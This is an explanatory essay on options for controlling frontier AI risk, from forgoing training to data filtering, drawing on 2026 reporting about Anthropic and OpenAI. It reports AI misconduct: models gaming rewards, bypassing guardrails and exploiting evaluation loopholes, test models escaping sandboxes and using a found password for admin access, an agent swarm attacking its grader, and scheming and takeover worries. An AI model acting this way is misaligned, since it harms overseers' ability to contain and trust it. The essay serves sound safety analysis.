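# Not Training, Not Releasing or Restricting Access: How the Options for Controlling Frontier AI Risk Differ

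## From training run to public use: where harm can arise and where it can be stopped

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A company worried about what such a model could do can decline to train it. It can also train the model and keep it inside the company, with or without letting staff use it, or give only a few outsiders access. These choices stop different harms. For example, a thief can copy an unreleased model from the company's servers, a risk the company avoids if it never trains the model.

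In late 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to restrict, withhold or stop training new frontier models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. One proposal was to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and reserve them for internal use. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) describes a milder version, in which companies could sell products for work and science without giving broad access to the model's full power, as both had done with early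 deployments of their most capable models. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

That last position rests partly on a worry about deception. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers could trick them, and that many existing safety schemes would then fail. If so, keeping the model in-house would not help much, since the people it would trick work there. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts are better evidence of what staff fear than of what the models would do. But an Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of the point on the record, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

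### The stages of a model's life

A developer decides to fund a new model before there is anything to test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff then collect and clean the training data. They can filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so the first practical chance to make a narrower model comes before training begins.

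Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other content over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which it can test or use, and which a thief could steal, before training ends.

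Post-training then shapes the behaviour and skills of the "base model" that pretraining produced. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements used to come largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run.

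A developer that cancels its next pretraining run but keeps applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model may still end up with a much more capable model. If the aim of not training is to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing, the decision has to cover whichever run would create the dangerous skill. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

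Developers begin testing a model before training is over, typically alternating between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications. They run checkpoints on sets of questions and practical tasks, often in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from the rest of the network). The tests are getting harder to trust because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. Testing also carries some danger, since finding out whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try.

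The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model for real work. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the world's most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's "Model 2" is an example. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic work (tasks that the model carries out over many steps with little supervision) and data generation, and that it had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it never intends to release. An "unreleased" model may therefore be confined to a test environment, or much of a company's daily work may depend on it. A developer can separate testing from internal use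 with a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which it may test the model but not use it for specified internal work.

Some models then go to chosen outside users. The Information reported that Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, with select partners in April 2026 instead of opening it to the public, and that OpenAI later planned to preview GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests and receive answers. General access works the same way, through a website, an app or an interface for other companies' software, except that anyone who accepts the terms can sign up. In both cases, the developer still holds the weights, so it can add filters, watch for abuse and cut users off.

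A developer can also release a model broadly while restricting some of its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricted access includes both limiting which outsiders can use a model and limiting what outsiders can use it for.

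When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download them. The developer cannot recall the weights or make downloaders keep the filters it built around the model. At every other stage, the developer still has something it can change.

### Five risk channels

A risk channel is a way a model can lead to harm. Five channels matter when deciding whether to train a model, withhold it or restrict access to it, and they arise at different times.

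Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces a checkpoint worth taking. They can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives theft as a reason a developer might have to halt development as well as deployment. It describes continued training as hazardous when the model is gaining dangerous capabilities and the company cannot protect its weights.

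A model can also do harm itself during training or testing, including the tests meant to establish whether it is safe, without any user asking for something harmful. Modern training has the model run code, use tools and earn rewards for passing tests. As Mills noted, more capable models get better at gaming those rewards, which can include bypassing safety guardrails when cheating raises the score. In the best-known case, unreleased models were responsible for the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

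A model deployed internally may do work that matters more than most of what customers ask for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that materially shapes the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining core systems. If a model with hidden faults writes the training data for its successor, it could pass those faults on. Stix and Pistillo worry in particular about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend.

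An employee or executive could also misuse a highly capable model with no outside oversight, and a small group within the company could use it to concentrate power. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal systems differ from those customers use: their configuration, their privileged access, and the high stakes of their work. Safety results for the customer version therefore may not apply to the version staff use.

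Chosen users can misuse a model or let it leak. Misuse is less likely than a leak if the developer has picked its partners well, but every partner adds accounts and staff that have to be secure. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's offensive cyber capabilities. In April 2026 the company was investigating reports that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

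Capabilities can also leak through distillation, in which somebody trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues warn that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights stay private, and they cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, and it cannot copy a model that a developer never trained.

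Misuse by the public is the most familiar channel. Among a very large number of users, some will want help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and a few will work patiently to get around the safeguards. METR argues that broad access becomes unsafe when the safeguards are weak relative to what the model can do, because determined people will then circumvent them. A public model may also misbehave when the user has no ill intent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI plans for both misuse and misalignment "at scale" once a model is outside the company. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its makers did not intend. Both risks belong to this channel because wide access multiplies them.

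### Which option closes which channel

In the table, "closed" means the option removes the route for the model in question. "Reduced" means the option makes harm by that route less likely or less severe. "Left open" means the option does nothing about the route, although other safeguards, such as better computer security, might.

| Option | Theft of weights | Harmful acts in training or testing | Internal deployment | Chosen users | The public |
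|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgoing training | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Training a narrower model | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Withholding release, no internal use | Left open | Left open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Withholding release, with internal use | Left open | Left open | Left open | Closed | Closed |
| Restricted access | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Reduced |
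| General release, weights kept by the developer | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

Only forgoing training prevents the risks in the two left-hand columns, because theft and harmful acts in training require only that a model exists. Withholding release addresses the risks on the right-hand side of the table. Whether it also prevents harm from internal deployment depends on a further decision that outsiders often cannot see. The dispute that Mills described is largely about how much danger lies in the first three columns. An internal-only policy will seem sufficient to someone who thinks that nearly all the risk comes from the public, but not to someone who fears theft or a model that deceives its own developers.

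Several cells are judgement calls. The "reduced" ratings for a narrower model hold only if the skill it lacks is the dangerous one; a model that knows little biology may still be very good at breaking into networks. Restricted access leaves the chosen-user channel open because those users would also have had the model under a general release, and they sometimes receive a version with fewer blocks on sensitive work. It reduces public misuse but does not reliably close that channel, since access can leak and some versions of the option give the public a limited product. An unused model on a few well-guarded machines should be harder to steal than one that serves customers from many data centres, but this is because of the guarding, which the developer could do under any of the options. Publishing open weights would go further than the bottom row, because anyone could get the model without stealing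 it.

The table also covers only one developer's model. If a rival builds something similar, part of the harm that the first developer avoided comes back, which is known as the replacement effect. The cells don't show how large each risk is, so "closed" in a column with little danger may be worth less than "reduced" in the column with most of it. They also don't show the value of the uses that a developer gives up.

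### Three ideas from workplace safety

Other industries have long had to choose between removing a danger and managing it, and their regulators describe this choice by distinguishing a hazard from a risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses "hazard" to mean something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, and "risk" to mean the likelihood that it will, together with a measure of the effect. In these terms, a dangerous model is a hazard, and every option that lets it exist is a way of managing the risk.

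The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by their general effectiveness. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists five steps. Elimination removes the hazard at the source, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink, after checking that the substitute brings no new risks. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people with barriers, ventilation or changes to equipment. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter a hazardous area. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last because it works only when people wear it correctly and consistently. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution can be hard to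 fit into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage.

The top of the ranking fits AI clearly, since forgoing training is elimination and training a narrower model is substitution. The lower levels fit more loosely. Sandboxes and secure servers resemble engineering controls, and a list of approved users is close to NIOSH's example of an administrative control, limiting access to hazardous machinery. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a related three-step method from international standards and orders AI safeguards by where they act, starting with the data, then the model and the surrounding system, and finally the wider world. A developer can use this kind of ranking to decide which measures to consider first, but not how much to give up for them.

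British law uses the phrase "reasonably practicable" for this. Employers must reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), a definition that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The term is narrower than "physically possible", because the owner of the hazard has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline* lists what to weigh: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the person knows or ought to know about the risk and the ways of reducing it, whether suitable ways exist, and, only after these, what they cost.

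Under the test of gross disproportion, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost far exceeds the risk it removes, and the employer must show this. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. There is no simple formula for the cases in between, but the larger the initial risk, the further costs may exceed benefits before the employer can refuse. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on ALARP.

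Reducing a risk as low as reasonably practicable still leaves some residual risk. HSE accepts that this will sometimes cause harm, because nobody can remove an activity's risk entirely without stopping the activity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this reasoning to frontier AI, where a developer might deploy a system despite some remaining risk on the ground that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. British inspectors mostly avoid such calculations by comparing an employer's measures with recognised good practice. For a new technology, there may be no recognised good practice, and HSE then expects a direct comparison of the risk with the sacrifice that a further measure would require.

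## The case for not training the model

One argument for not training a model, the elimination step in the hierarchy of controls, is that it works without the safeguards the other options need. A developer that trains a model but doesn't release it needs computer security that keeps thieves out, test environments that contain the model, and a way to notice when the model misleads the developer's staff. A developer that restricts access also needs trustworthy partners.

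Safeguards do fail. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in October that four of its models had accessed outside computer systems during tests before launch, because a misconfigured test environment had stayed connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator privileges on an outside system. Withholding release could not have prevented this, because it happened before release. Configuring the test environment correctly could have, and would have cost far less than cancelling a model. Any one known fault is therefore a weak reason not to train a model, but faults that nobody has found yet are a stronger one, because forgoing training guards against those too.

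Forgoing training is also easy to reverse. A developer that declines a run in November can start it in January, whereas deleting a trained model undoes the decision to train only if nobody else has a copy. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model would be can therefore wait and still train it later. Waiting also costs less than shelving a finished model, which would require the company to write off what it spent on training.

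Finally, outsiders can check more easily whether a large training run is taking place than what staff do with a model. Carlsmith (2026) notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it some leverage.

### What counts as the hazard

In a factory that uses a toxic chemical, the chemical is the hazard and the workers are the people at risk. If the factory stops using it, they are safe from it, whatever the factory next door uses. It is less obvious what an AI developer would have to remove.

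Cancelling a training run removes the hazard posed by that model, but it may not prevent a dangerous capability, such as breaking into networks without human help, because the developer can train an existing base model further with reinforcement learning. It also doesn't affect models that already have the capability. Even if companies trained nothing new, the unreleased models that worry Mills's sources would remain on the companies' servers, as easy to steal or misuse as before.

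The hazard could also be the research programme that produces the models. Researchers find better algorithms in small experiments, and each improvement lowers the computing power needed for a given level of capability. A spy or a departing employee can take such an idea without copying any weights. Carlsmith considers algorithmic progress much harder to restrain than access to computing power, because algorithmic research is harder to monitor and prevent. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes a restriction can produce more capable models. If the research programme is the hazard, cancelling a single training run does not eliminate it.

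The factory comparison also fails because a frontier model can harm people who have no connection with its developer. Those people gain little from one firm's decision not to train a model if a rival builds the same thing. A firm acting alone can eliminate only the risks from its own copy, such as theft from its servers or an accident in its own tests. People who talk about stopping dangerous AI also have other risks in mind.

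A developer that gives up a model able to find software flaws avoids the danger but also loses the model's value for defence, whereas a printer who gives up solvent-based ink can still print. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

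### Who wants training to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, wants governments to agree on a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that humans could go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence before knowing how to control it. They also fear geopolitical instability and misuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their paper, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or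 makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use current AI applications that are safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would begin sooner and with less agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. It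 thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it sees little hope of making the risk very small without an international deal.

Staff at the AI companies are divided over how much to ask for. In July 2026, employees of several of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI progress, which the world lacks. These tools would make it possible to slow down later. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100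 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke there (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

Apart from the employees who told Mills that the companies should stop training new models, these people mostly call on governments or the whole industry to act. Their arguments make a stronger case for everyone to stop training than for one company to stop alone.

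### Amodei's objection to a pause

Amodei has written two essays on slowing down and does not propose stopping in either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but that pacing does not mean halting model training. Two developments persuaded him that this was necessary. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

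Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about aligning stronger ones. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. This argument also supports his opponents' case, because if researchers can already learn so much from existing models, a developer could do much of the alignment work without training the next one.

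In the second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

"Infeasible" has to refer to the industry or the world, since one company can put off its own training. The argument therefore depends mostly on "undesirable", and especially on the belief that AI can be built safely. If it can't, the benefits might never arrive, and getting ahead of authoritarian states would mean building something dangerous first. Lifland rejects that belief, at least on the timescale Amodei seems to have in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than argues for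 it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

Amodei has another reason for not stopping alone. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers will spread them. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better for the leading company, and a company that stopped training would soon lose the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a safety-minded leader also draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence, and that Amodei concedes the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind.

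A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the argument with numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when the careful company moves quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This calculation holds only if rivals fully replace the company that stops and if that company's care really adds 20 points to the odds. If the careful company's own chances are closer to 60%, these numbers give it little reason to keep going.

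The two sides are closer on law than on principle. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block training, but would rather slow everything by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to such limits but prefers safety conditions because they reward companies for making their technology safer. Both would control AI before release, but Amodei would let a company proceed once it had met the conditions, while Lifland's cap would slow even companies with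 excellent safeguards.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a base model has learned to predict text. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not restrain capabilities that a model gains after pretraining.

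### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He thinks safe development depends on this ability, on progress in making new capabilities safe, and on the ability to judge how much risk a new capability brings.

He argues that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it, and that humanity could be destroyed if there is too little time before the next stage of AI. In his view, anyone who accepts that this is a realistic possibility but still opposes significant restraint is in effect planning for humanity to die in those cases. His argument is strongest for what he calls "building the brakes", which means having the option to stop if stronger evidence of danger arrives. People who disagree about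 whether to stop now could still agree on that, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for something close to it.

Carlsmith is less confident about restraint in practice, especially between countries. A plain halt, which he calls "red-lighting", is simpler to design than a system that also allows safety research during the halt and approves further development afterwards ("green-lighting"). International bodies that evaluate models and approve next steps would probably need access to participating countries' algorithms and other secrets. He also thinks restraint could do net harm, mainly because many international schemes would concentrate power and because countries could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Restraint could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or create an "overhang", where progress accumulates during the halt and then reaches a society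 that has not adapted to it.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

In his second essay, in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

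In recent months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now transferring more than 100 others. But it did not stop smaller-scale research and development, which, as Rojas noted, Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. This is a small version of the overhang Carlsmith describes, because the training run that starts in January will benefit from whatever researchers learn during the delay.

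Delaying training works as elimination while the delay lasts. Once the run begins, the risks of theft and training accidents return, and the value of the delay depends on how much security and alignment improved during it. Anthropic is in effect refusing to create the hazard until the engineering controls are ready. Weight security is a good reason to delay training rather than only the release, since training on schedule would give thieves a model to steal months earlier.

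Critics questioned how much Anthropic had given up. Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only days while other research continued. Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Public information cannot rule this out, but outside evaluators, including METR, may be able to check because Anthropic has given them employee-like access. Investors did not treat the delay as a heavy loss. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer halt would cost.

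Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company had delayed a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft. This could be the six-week delay to the run in Amodei's essay, since six weeks is more than a month and weight security was a main reason both times. However, the timing suggests two separate delays. Press accounts of the filing describe a delay that had already happened, but the run in Amodei's essay was not due to start until November. The Anthropic spokesperson who talked to Mills in late November also mentioned a delay to a "recent" model, which is an odd description of one the company had not begun to train. Still,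 the company may have decided by October to postpone the November run. According to Radar Digital, the filing gave no date and named no model, and Rojas found no model name in the essay either. Two separate delays seem somewhat more likely than one, but the evidence is inconclusive.

If there were two, Anthropic had put security ahead of its training schedule before Amodei publicly argued for doing so. That would also complicate the reading in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the prospectus meant Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators.

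Both delays differ from the summer's training pauses, which followed incidents. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause training. Anthropic temporarily interrupted some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments after its own incidents. Fortune (2026) quoted an AI commentator known as Roon, who hoped that next time the companies would act "proactively", before any loss of control. The November decision was proactive in this sense, if Amodei's account is right.

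### How a training delay became a release delay

Several outlets reported that Anthropic had delayed a release. The page title of Nolan's article says that the company "hits pause on the release of its next AI model", and the opening sentence repeats this, but the next sentence says that Anthropic had pushed back training. The headline of Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, could refer to either release or training. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had delayed the model's public release by six weeks and limited its use by employees. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Ortutay correctly reported a delay to training.

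The mistake is understandable because Amodei described several kinds of restraint in one essay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests. It had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It would also try a 14-day waiting period before using new frontier models to improve the capabilities of later ones. CyberScoop quoted Amodei on the first two measures and applied the six weeks to them.

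| What Anthropic did | Does the model exist? | What this holds back | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | No | Every channel through the new model | Risks from existing models; smaller-scale research |
| Paused general release | Yes | Misuse by the public | Theft, accidents in testing, internal use |
| Limited internal deployment | Yes | Part of the internal use | Theft, accidents in testing |
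| Adopted a 14-day waiting period | Yes, once trained | Use in capabilities research, for two weeks | Theft, accidents in testing, other internal use |

The model had no weights, but someone who read only the release version would think a finished model was already on Anthropic's servers. January is the earliest month in which pretraining will start, with weeks or months of training and testing to follow, but the same reader might mistake it for a launch date. Anthropic has not given a launch date.

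## The case for training a narrower or less capable model

Substitution comes just below elimination in the hierarchy of controls. For an AI developer, it means training a model that learns most of the useful skills but not the dangerous one. If it works, an employee with bad intentions has less to exploit, and a thief who copies the weights gets a less dangerous model. Filters around a model don't make stolen weights less dangerous.

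### Ways to leave a capability out

The bluntest method is to train a smaller model or cap the computing power for a training run. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes scaling laws in which a language model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as developers increase the computing power, the training data and the number of parameters. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, so a smaller run should produce a weaker model. But a cap lowers useful skills along with dangerous ones, and it would have to come down as better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion and used the same computing power, because Chinchilla's developers trained it on four times as much data.

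A developer can also build a specialist model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests using distillation to make a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. It is unclear how well this would stop someone from reconstructing the missing capability. The developer would also need several specialist models to cover different uses, and if they are distilled from a frontier model, thieves can still steal that model.

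A narrow model can still be dangerous in its own field. Protein language models are very narrow because they learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Yet Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, warn that these models could help somebody design new pathogens. NIOSH's advice to check a substitute for new risks therefore applies to narrow models too.

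Most of the research concerns a third method, removing hazardous material from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. In the first stage, a simple program searched every training document for those terms and let through the more than 90% that contained too few of them. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, examined the rest and rejected those that scored above a set threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

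In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a finer filter that removed individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. A news article could then stay in the training set without its one sentence about a disease.

A developer can keep hazardous material in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a removable part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject could change only the reserved part. When the model trained on text labelled as safe, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest learned to work without it. Unlabelled text trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does,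 because hazardous text that nobody labelled still tends to change mainly the reserved part.

"Unlearning" methods work on a finished model. One of the best known, RMU, fine-tunes the model until its internal processing of the unwanted subject turns to noise, while trying to leave its other processing unchanged. Both unlearning and confinement create the capability before deleting it, so a thief who copies an earlier checkpoint gets the capability too. Filtering, if it works, avoids this risk because no checkpoint has the capability.

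Some researchers would build models without the ability to act, or at least without the drive to. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. The design is meant to reduce the danger of a model acting against its makers' wishes. It does less to prevent misuse, since a system that only answers questions could still explain how to make a pathogen. Someone could also turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to succeed and then carries out the answer.

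### What the filtering experiments found

Researchers mostly test these methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but not itself hazardous. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and Shilov and colleagues removed biology as a whole. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic came closer to testing the removal of dangerous knowledge itself. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and compared models trained from scratch with and without that information.

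| Experiment | Models | Effect on the unwanted subject | Cost to other skills | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Chance level on the harder form of the test; a smaller drop on multiple choice | None found outside biology | Substantial, up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Language, "medium" size | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | No significant drop | Not tested |
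| Shilov and colleagues | Language, 254 million | More biology removed than by filtering, for the same general skill | Training on general knowledge 6% less efficient | 92 million tokens to undo, against 13 million for RMU |
| Rathi and Radford | Language, 61 million to 1.8 billion | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU |
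| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 8 million to 3 billion | Worse predictions for viral proteins | Almost none for other proteins | Under $80 of computing to undo |

All five teams made their models weaker in the unwanted subject with little loss elsewhere, but the size of the reduction varied a great deal. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, but that is a third of the unfiltered model's small margin over guessing, so two-thirds of the margin remained. In the protein models, most of the loss was on retroviruses, and predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly changed, so the average loss offers little reassurance about an influenza pandemic.

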